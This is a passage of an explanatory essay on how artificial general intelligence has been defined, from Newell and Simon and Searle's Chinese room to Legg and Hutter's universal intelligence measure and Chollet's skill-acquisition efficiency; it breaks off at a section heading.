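Newell and Simon recognised intelligence by its effects, whether a person or a machine produced them, and then predicted what they would find inside any system that produced them. Their account is therefore a capability criterion with a hypothesis attached, although it is often treated as a definition by inner workings. Simon also separated the criterion from the hypothesis in later talks. In 1983, Creative Computing reported him saying that a system able to process symbols can think if someone programs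 it appropriately, and that the way to find out whether a person or a computer is thinking is to set it a problem.

Newell and Simon acknowledged that their claim was a hypothesis and could be wrong. As evidence that symbols were sufficient, they cited twenty years of programs that played games, scheduled work, interpreted pictures and handled some language. Chess programs had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. But each program worked only in its own area, so together they didn't show that anyone could organise a symbol system to be general.

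Newell and Simon's evidence that symbols were necessary was weaker. It came partly from psychology, where programs like GPS reproduced many of the steps people reported when solving problems aloud. But logic puzzles require people to manipulate symbols, and people can't report how they recognise a face. The rest was the lack of a rival theory specific enough to compete. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which remains useful even though germs don't cause every disease. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a single generally intelligent machine without symbols would refute the claim that symbols are necessary.

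### McCarthy on the missing generality

McCarthy's own Turing Award lecture, in 1971, was about generality, but he never published it because he couldn't put his thoughts into satisfactory written form. He returned to the subject in 1986. He thought AI programs' lack of generality had been obvious even in 1958, and he found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever".

McCarthy described two symptoms. A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with how it stored data. And nobody knew how to build a general store of common-sense knowledge that any program could consult, such as what happens when a robot moves an object, what people usually know about their families, and how buying and selling work.

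MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for working out from symptoms and laboratory tests which bacterium was making a patient ill, but it couldn't represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Programs of this type also couldn't work out why canning preserves food. They could check the bacteria in a jar one at a time, but they couldn't reason that heating a sealed jar kills all of them, however many there are.

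McCarthy's remedy was to write common-sense facts in formal logic, and he admitted that it had gone badly. A rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete. Logicians found a way to say that birds fly unless something is abnormal, but people kept thinking of situations in which some other rule failed. McCarthy concluded that "there simply isn't a most general context" in which to write the rules.

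He also wrote that he might be discouraged from the logical approach if people using other methods had significant success in achieving generality. LLMs have now had that kind of success. They can explain canning, or why a bird stuck in concrete can't fly, without anyone having written rules for either.

### Searle's Chinese room

McCarthy thought symbolic programs couldn't yet do enough, but Searle thought that no amount of ability would show that they understood anything. His "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) separated two views of AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists state and test theories precisely. Strong AI holds that a suitably programmed computer really understands things and has other mental states. Searle named Newell and Simon among those who claimed that computers have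 the same kind of cognition as people.

The words "weak" and "strong" can mislead because they don't describe how capable a system is. Even a machine that outperformed every human expert at everything would not establish strong AI in Searle's sense.

His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. A reader infers, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Programs like Schank's could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program understood the story.

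Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes other characters back. The rules make his answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. He is doing what the computer does, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the story either.

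He later set the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. A computer program works by manipulating symbols according to their form, whatever they mean.
2. A mind has thoughts with meaning: they are about things such as hamburgers.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

The room supports step 3, and most critics attack that step.

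According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the rule book, the notes and the stored text. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, and there would be no other part of the system that could understand it.

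That answer is not conclusive, because it assumes that if the man contains the system and doesn't understand Chinese, then the system doesn't either. But a person contains many processes with properties that the person doesn't have. Some philosophers argue that the memorised program would produce a second mind, one that understands Chinese and knows nothing of the man's childhood. This sounds strange, but the scenario is already strange, since it requires a man to memorise a program of that size.

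According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because the room is cut off from the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, it could connect the symbol for "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know that and is still only following rules. Searle again draws a conclusion about what the whole system knows from what the man inside it knows, so his argument won't persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply.

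The example is persuasive largely because we picture one man with a book. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that took the Turing test, needs about 810 billion arithmetic steps for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one step per second would need about 26,000 years to produce one. It's hard to trust anyone's intuition about whether a process of that size could understand something. In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. He sees no light because he waves it far too slowly, but he might conclude that light can't be electromagnetic waves.

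Searle considered the brain a machine, and allowed that another machine might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied that running a program could supply those powers, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. His opponents reply that some simulations produce the real thing, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. The dispute is about whether simulating understanding produces understanding, and the Chinese room doesn't settle it.

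### Why later definitions dropped both criteria

Searle shows that good answers don't logically guarantee understanding. But nobody could apply a definition of AGI that required understanding. The Chinese room gives the same answers whether or not anything in it understands Chinese, so asking it questions wouldn't settle the matter. Looking inside wouldn't either, because Searle and his critics already agree about what is in the room.

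Consciousness raises the same difficulty, and Turing declined to make his test wait for a solution, which still doesn't exist. In 2025 *Nature* published an experiment in which supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, then tested the predictions on 256 people. The results went against important parts of both theories. Without agreement on what makes a human brain conscious, scientists can hardly certify that a machine is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for features that are important in various theories of consciousness, but a system's result depends on which theories the tester believes.

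Morris and colleagues therefore leave consciousness out of their definition. This makes little difference to most people who use a definition. An employer, for example, can find out whether a machine can run a payroll department without knowing whether it is conscious.

Symbols dropped out of definitions for a different reason. Researchers could look inside successful systems, and they mostly found no symbols there. During the 2010s, neural networks overtook older methods at recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. Their developers hadn't written rules describing cats or grammar, and the networks stored what they learned in millions of numerical parameters, few of which mean anything on their own.

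Newell and Simon called their hypothesis a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems. Read that way, LLMs count against it, because their breadth comes from training on text and not from a system of designating symbols that someone built. A defender can correctly reply that the hypothesis still stands because LLMs run on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems, but this makes the hypothesis nearly empty, since weather forecasting programs run on them too.

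There is also evidence that symbols help. LLMs read and write symbols, and they often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, run programs or use a calculator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, still argues that general intelligence needs explicit symbols. He may be right that they would make a system more reliable, but that would be a discovery about AGI, and putting symbols in the definition would assume it in advance.

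### The case for looking inside

A capability criterion relies on a sample of tasks, and how a system works affects how far its results on that sample generalise. If an algebra test repeats last year's questions, a student who memorised the answers and a student who solves the equations can both get full marks. To tell them apart, the teacher needs either new questions or some knowledge of how each student got the answers.

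Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a similar result in a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a neural network of the kind used in LLMs to predict the orbits of planets. It did this well, so they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. Its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the laws that did fit them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned shortcuts for predicting orbits without learning the physics that would have carried over to other problems.

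Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, can sometimes detect such shortcuts directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of the company's models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated an internal pattern for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". At least in this case, the model was combining two facts and had not simply memorised the answer.

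The same study shows why a conversation is a poor way to find out how a model works. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the total and another to get the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. An examiner in Turing's oral examination would have heard a good explanation of a method the model hadn't used.

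When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal patterns for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, and only then chose a word in the right language. Searle's rule book, by contrast, matches Chinese characters only with other Chinese characters. Searle could still answer that these patterns are more symbols without meaning. Interpretability can show how a system organises its information, but it can't settle this argument, because the two sides would disagree even with a complete description of the machine.

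So there's a reasonable case for a modest process criterion, such as requiring that a system reach its answers by methods that carry over to new problems. Researchers could partly test this by interpreting the system's inner workings, though not yet very well. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Where interpretability fails, a tester can still give the system problems unlike any in its training, but that is again a test of capability.

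Consciousness may also matter morally, because people may have duties towards a machine that can suffer, however limited its abilities. That is a good reason to study machine consciousness, but whether a machine has general intelligence is a separate question. A conscious machine might be able to do very little, and nobody has shown that a very capable one must be conscious.

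## How the term AGI arose, and Legg's two definitions

The first known definition of "artificial general intelligence" did not require consciousness. It appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns machines that would build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves. A country with such machines might multiply its arsenal in about a day, and Gubrud feared that its rivals would feel pressure to strike first. He thought advanced AI could create much the same danger without any nanotechnology.

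### Gubrud's replacement for the human brain

Gubrud used the term AGI for AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", learn general knowledge and reason with it, and replace human minds in almost any industrial or military work. Morris and colleagues classify this definition as an analogy to the human brain and write that it emphasises processes. Taken alone, Gubrud's sentence partly supports this reading, because a machine that could do every job in an army, but with simpler and slower circuits than a brain has, would not strictly qualify.

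The rest of Gubrud's passage, however, supports reading his definition as, on the whole, a capability criterion. He wrote that such systems may follow the design of the human brain but don't have to, and that they needn't be conscious or have any other ability their work doesn't require. They must be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. These tasks are jobs, and the standard is whatever the people who now do them achieve. The references to the brain's complexity and speed look more like an estimate of the computing power required, since Gubrud goes on to cite a forecast of when computers would equal brains for the same money.

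He defined AGI by the jobs it could do because of his argument about war, which applies whether or not the machine has experiences. He thought people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War. Even highly motivated workers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and they resist being herded into senseless wars. Computers had already replaced human brains in many kinds of work, but no machine could yet replace them in general. Once one could, he argued, a factory could make copies of it without the twenty years a person needs to grow up and go to school.

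*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look more like a general theory of intelligence than it was. The definition still holds up well. Gubrud expected AI to take "varied and unexpected forms" that only roughly resembled people, as LLMs do, but LLMs don't meet his definition of AGI. They can summarise intelligence reports but can't run a mine, so they are not a general replacement for the human brain.

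### A title for Goertzel's book

The AI researchers who made the term popular had not read Gubrud. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, put it in 2001. Goertzel didn't love the phrase but liked the other suggestions less, and only heard about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

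Goertzel and Legg wanted a name that would set their subject apart from narrow AI, of which Deep Blue was the obvious example. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel rejected that name partly because Searle had given it another meaning, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a machine as strong at chess as Deep Blue.

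The word "general" also recalled the g factor from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman attributed this to a shared factor he called g, for general intelligence. Goertzel considered the connection a strength of the new name, but it may mislead. MIRI notes that its imaginary bundle of narrow programs would probably show similar correlations, because extra computing power would improve many of them at once. A machine could therefore have something like a g factor without being able to handle any new problem.

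Goertzel admitted that no real system would ever be totally general and that nobody had a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. His book with Pennachin nonetheless gave a definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote. By this definition, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it didn't know about when it was created. Goertzel (2007) more briefly described a system that can reflect on itself and learn and adapt creatively. He complained that very little research aimed at such systems, because the work was harder in practice than narrow AI and harder mathematically than the theory of totally general AI.

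The condition about new problems is the most useful part, because it excludes both Deep Blue and the bundle of programs. It is also fairly easy to test by inventing a card game, explaining the rules and seeing whether the system plays sensibly. LLMs can often play such a game from the prompt alone, though they may not get better with a month's practice, as a person would.

Autonomy is harder to justify as a requirement. A machine that could solve any problem people gave it, but did nothing until they asked, would lack autonomy without being any less able. The case for requiring self-understanding is mixed. The LLM that misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59 lacked it, but people often can't explain how they do things either. In a more modest sense, such as knowing when one is likely to be wrong, self-understanding is a practical ability that a tester can measure. Burnell and colleagues include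 it in their list of abilities as "metacognition".

### The tasks people can typically do

Legg has defined general intelligence in two ways, only one of which refers to people. His informal definition is that an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This definition omits the self-understanding and autonomy in Goertzel's definition and the reference to the brain in Gubrud's. It is short and easy to grasp, but it doesn't specify which tasks count or which people set the standard.

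"Cognitive" is meant to exclude tasks like lifting boxes, but most activities are only partly cognitive. Making dinner from leftovers involves planning a meal, chopping vegetables and noticing that the fish smells off. The planning is cognitive and the chopping probably isn't, but noticing the smell is hard to classify. People can do some other tasks only after spending time in a particular place, such as knowing after a month in an office which colleague will answer a question. An LLM will look much more like an AGI if the tester chooses only tasks that fit in a prompt.

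"People" is just as vague, because it doesn't name a comparison group. An LLM could match the typical adult at chemistry and still fall well short of the typical chemist.

Two papers from 2026 fill these gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes AGI to mean the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a generous standard, since a system could meet it and still fail at a large minority of what people do. Burnell and colleagues instead divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, learning and social cognition. They suspect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. They propose comparing the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, using the same instructions and tools. This group is clearly defined, although it excludes many of the world's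 adults.

### A measure without people

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots. An IQ score was unsuitable because it only ranks a person against other people. Ranking machines against each other would also be a problem, because some might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the comparison group would change whenever somebody built a new one. Legg and Hutter therefore looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of it mathematically.

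At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward.

In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and a good player will eventually notice and start guessing "two".

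Legg and Hutter used rewards because they couldn't assume that an agent would understand instructions. People train dogs with treats for the same reason. The dog always wants the treat, but the trainer can make getting it depend on almost any trick.

The next step is to give the agent a score for one environment, which means deciding how much early rewards count compared with later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 every turn. A second agent experiments for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first is ahead, 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it is behind, 900 to 936. Researchers often discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any such rate is arbitrary. If each reward is worth 5 per cent less than the one before, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead.

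Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a discount rate by allowing only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. An environment that gives most of its reward early then favours fast learners, while one that gives it late favours patient ones. The agent's score in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there, which lies between 0 and 1.

To get a "wide range", Legg and Hutter included every environment of this kind that a computer program could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same first four terms, followed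 by 58. Examiners mark 58 wrong because it needs a much more complicated rule.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, K(μ), measures how complicated it is by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Legg and Hutter gave each environment a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing the shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

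Putting the parts together gives the universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all the environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In words, take the agent's expected reward in each environment, multiply it by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

### Three environments and what they show about breadth

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.5 in all of them gets half the sum of the weights, or about 0.141. The table compares this agent with two specialists.

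| Agent | Score at K = 2 | Score at K = 5 | Score at K = 10 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Perfect only in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Perfect only in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The all-rounder easily beats the agent that has mastered only the most complex environment, but loses to the one that has mastered only the simplest. To tie with that second agent, it would have to score about 0.89 in every environment. The measure therefore rewards doing well in simple environments, and an agent needs breadth only because there are a great many of them.

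This is still true with infinitely many environments. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of the simplest environments must carry all but 0.01 of the total weight. Two agents that do equally well in those environments can differ in overall score by at most 0.01, however much better one is in more complicated ones. "A wide range of environments" therefore means mainly a wide range of simple ones, although that finite set could be astronomically large, and scoring well on it would still be a significant achievement.

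The weights depend on how long a description the environment needs, not on how hard it is to succeed there, so a simple environment isn't necessarily easy. The rules of Go are short, for example, but learning to play well takes years. A very complicated environment can also be as easy as possible, if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It scores very high at chess but can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because describing it takes a fairly long program. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. The learner picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise. It would lose to any competent chess player, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments, so Legg and Hutter conclude that it has the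 higher universal intelligence.

The basic learner misses other patterns. If the environment rewards an agent only for doing something different from last time, the learner can't learn this, because its table doesn't include its own previous action. A longer memory solves that problem, but not the problem of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward now, while climbing gives none until the next turn, when sliding down gives a much larger one. To choose climbing, the agent has to plan at least two turns ahead. Each improvement raises Υ, which is some evidence that the measure matches what people mean by intelligence.

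AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible futures.

### Efficiency, people and language models

AIXI succeeds through unlimited calculation, which many researchers would not call intelligence. Goertzel's best-known definition, as MIRI quotes it, is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments "using limited computational resources". Wang's definition similarly requires a system to work without enough knowledge or resources. Legg and Hutter reply that such conditions are either unnecessary, because every real machine has limits, or wrong. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody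 would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Similarly, they would count Block's look-up table as highly intelligent if it worked across enough environments.

The rat is a good example against scoring intelligence per unit of brain. It is less convincing against the view that intelligence means finding good answers without trying every option, because the rat would be doing that too. People who hold that view want to judge intelligence by how a system reaches its answers, and Legg and Hutter are openly uninterested in that.

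Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score on Υ. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wondered whether people would do particularly well compared with some learning algorithms. Υ therefore has a maximum but doesn't mark human level or a threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* treats the lack of a threshold as an advantage, since AI can then improve along a continuum. It uses the median human to say roughly where AGI begins and AIXI to define the upper limit. However, nobody has worked out the median human's Υ, so the point where AGI begins can't yet be placed on the Υ scale.

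It's also unclear where an LLM would rank. It can often pick up a simple pattern from a few examples, which would raise its Υ score. But its knowledge of French and contract law would add little to that score, because most simple environments involve neither. And once its parameters are fixed, it can learn only from the part of its history that still fits in the prompt. An LLM might therefore do much better by Legg's informal definition than by the formal one.

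### A score that nobody can compute

No program can compute K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter one does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. So nobody can calculate Υ exactly for ChatGPT or for a person.

Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have given a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though no finite set of checks could rule out every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes certain checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if a definition of AGI names a fixed set of tasks, developers can build a system just for those tasks. This is a good reason to keep the concept separate from the test, but without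 a test, a definition isn't enough to determine whether a particular machine is an AGI.

A tester could approximate the measure by running the agent in randomly generated environments and weighting the results. Instead of K, the tester could use a quantity that also counts a program's running time and that, unlike K, a computer can calculate. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test along these lines in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

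José Hernández-Orallo had already used a computable measure of complexity to build the C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles. "A, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. "A, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12, because it mixes two sequences, and the next letter is g. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with people. But the C-Test only requires predictions, and they thought a test should also require the agent to act and deal with the consequences.

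Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an "anytime" test. A tester who doesn't know whether the subject is an ape, a person or a machine can't tell how hard the first tasks should be or how long to continue. According to a summary of their research project, anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the test would quickly find roughly the right difficulty and then give a better estimate the longer it ran, so a tester could stop early and still have a usable score.

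This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the measure is impractical. But it also brings back some choices Legg and Hutter tried to avoid, because the score now depends on which environments the test samples and what it uses in place of K.

### Whose idea of simple?

A program's length depends on the programming language. Describing chess takes pages in most languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in command for the game. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a "reference machine", in effect the language for measuring complexity, and their choice affects every weight.

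They point out that the effect has a limit. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator, so changing languages adds at most the translator's length to K. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, so even an 8-bit change alters it by a factor of 256. In the example with three environments, a language that swapped the complexities of the simplest and the most complex would also swap the two specialists' scores. The one that scored 0.001 would score 0.25, although neither agent had changed.

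Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant solution. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a badly chosen reference machine can make even AIXI behave absurdly. If the shortest programs all describe worlds that permanently stop giving rewards once the agent departs from some pointless routine, the best strategy is to keep following the routine. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective, which seriously undermines Legg and Hutter's claim that it is objective.

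Other critics don't accept that simplicity should matter so much. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter give an example in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" For each of the first twelve, he gives you the note if you say yes. Any intelligent person would then say yes to the thirteenth, but if you do, he will shoot you. Someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think yes is still the intelligent answer, because intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed given what you know. That seems right, but it assumes that the simple pattern was more likely to continue, and a sceptic about Occam's razor would ask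 what justifies that assumption.

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, roughly, no method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. The critic Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't count all environments equally. But it follows that anyone who calls one agent more intelligent than another must treat some environments as more important. Occam's razor is one way to choose those environments, and a sceptic who rejects it needs another. François Chollet later argued for choosing tasks that matter to humans.

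### Reward as the only goal

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. This can cover many kinds of tasks, since an environment can give reward for winning a game, proving a theorem or keeping a plant alive. But the framework doesn't account for an agent that wants something else. A person who got bored with the coin game and started guessing at random would get a low score, and so would an animal that wasn't hungry.

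Tests on animals have a related problem. A rat that fails to press the right lever may be unable to solve the task, or may not have worked out what the task is. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that tests based on reward don't distinguish between the two. People and LLMs can usually just be told what to do, so for them the measure partly tests the ability to work out a task from rewards, which they rarely need.

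Legg and Hutter also discuss the objection that reward isn't part of the world. A burn hurts because of something in the person who touches the stove, so reward arguably belongs inside the agent. But if the agent controlled its own reward, the perfect strategy would be to give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a third part, separate from the agent and the environment, that sets the reward based on the state of the world. For simplicity, they had the environment set the reward instead.

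Treating goals as given works for a definition, because Legg and Hutter can stipulate what each environment rewards. It works less well as an account of intelligence in people, who spend much of their lives deciding what to aim for. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, measures how well an agent pursues a goal that somebody else has set, so being good at choosing goals would not raise a person's score.

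### Minimal AGI

When Legg makes forecasts, he uses the informal definition. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which he described three stages. A minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. A full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. The third stage is artificial superintelligence.

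Legg's two definitions partly answer which people an AGI must match, but leave open which tasks it must be able to do. Minimal AGI needs to do only what most people can do, while full AGI must also do what very few people can.

In that interview Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

An AI system reaches minimal AGI only when it has every ordinary human ability, so Legg's forecast depends on the ordinary abilities AI systems are worst at. A brilliant proof doesn't bring minimal AGI closer, because most people can't produce one. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that good tests were lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, all of which most people use every day. Unless somebody builds those tests and sets the pass mark beforehand, people could still disagree in January 2028 about whether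 Legg was right.

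## Learning new tasks: Shanahan and Chollet

A machine can learn a skill or have it built in. Legg's informal definition allows for both, since it covers only what a machine can do. In *The Technological Singularity* (2015), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, made learning the main requirement. Morris and colleagues quote his definition of AGI as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks and can learn to do "as broad a range of tasks as a human". Ten years earlier, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had made a similar suggestion, calling for systems that people could teach to do jobs.

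Shanahan's definition solves a problem with definitions that list the skills of many jobs, since no single person has them all. A typical school-leaver could learn to be a nurse, a bricklayer or a tax adviser without yet being any of them, and under this definition a machine in the same position could already be an AGI. However, testing takes much longer, because someone has to teach the machine first.

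### Common sense, creativity and a body

Shanahan thought that AI mainly lacked common sense and creativity. He used "common sense" to mean a grasp of how the everyday physical and social world works, and "creativity" to mean the ability to come up with new behaviour, which could be as modest as finding a way to cut the household bills. A learner needs creativity to come up with things to try and common sense to predict what will happen. Three years later, he told a conference in Dublin that AI still lacked a child's common sense and was still poor at trying out new ideas, according to The Irish Times' *Machines won’t be taking over yet, says leading robotics expert*.

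Shanahan's definition doesn't mention a body. His book *The Technological Singularity* considers simulating a brain in detail, and John Wyatt's 2020 review notes that the simulated brain could control either a robot or a virtual body. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) required only that an agent sense its environment and act on it. He was probably right to leave the body out, because LLMs have since learned a lot of common sense from text alone.

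When the book appeared, the most impressive learning programs mastered one game at a time. DeepMind's DQN could learn dozens of Atari games, but a network trained on one was no use for another. Shanahan ran DQN in his laboratory and watched its gunship in Space Invaders flicker about "for hours and hours being utterly useless" before it became very good. He thought DQN learned slowly because it didn't represent the game in terms of objects, movements and simple rules, as people do.

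His definition sets no minimum learning speed, though. A version of DQN that could eventually learn every human task, but needed several lifetimes of practice for each, would satisfy the wording.

### How developers buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence solely by the speed of learning. He argued that high skill is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence because developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or giving it almost unlimited practice.

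OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet compared such systems to a lookup table that finds the most similar stored situation and copies the response. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling new situations.

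Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it. But a chess program's skill may come from the intelligence of its engineers. Chollet concluded that skill at a particular task never proves intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". The full definition depends on four things:

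- Scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much people care about it.
- Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts on a task. Knowledge that doesn't help with the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system as it practises.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest way of handling the practice situations has to change before it works in the test.

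Chollet limited his definition of intelligence to tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for every possible agent. He compared intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody can survive unaided on Venus, so even the fittest body is "general" only within limits. Minds have similar limits, since people are very good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest.

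He also illustrated generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a learner knows that the point at –0.75 is "false" and the one at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on a test point at –0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. For Chollet, intelligence includes preparing for situations that the simplest explanation of the past doesn't cover. Legg and Hutter had relied much more heavily on simplicity.

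In simplified form, the contribution of each task is:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over all the tasks in the scope. The full formula also reduces the score of a system that learns a task only some of the time.

### Twenty rounds or a million

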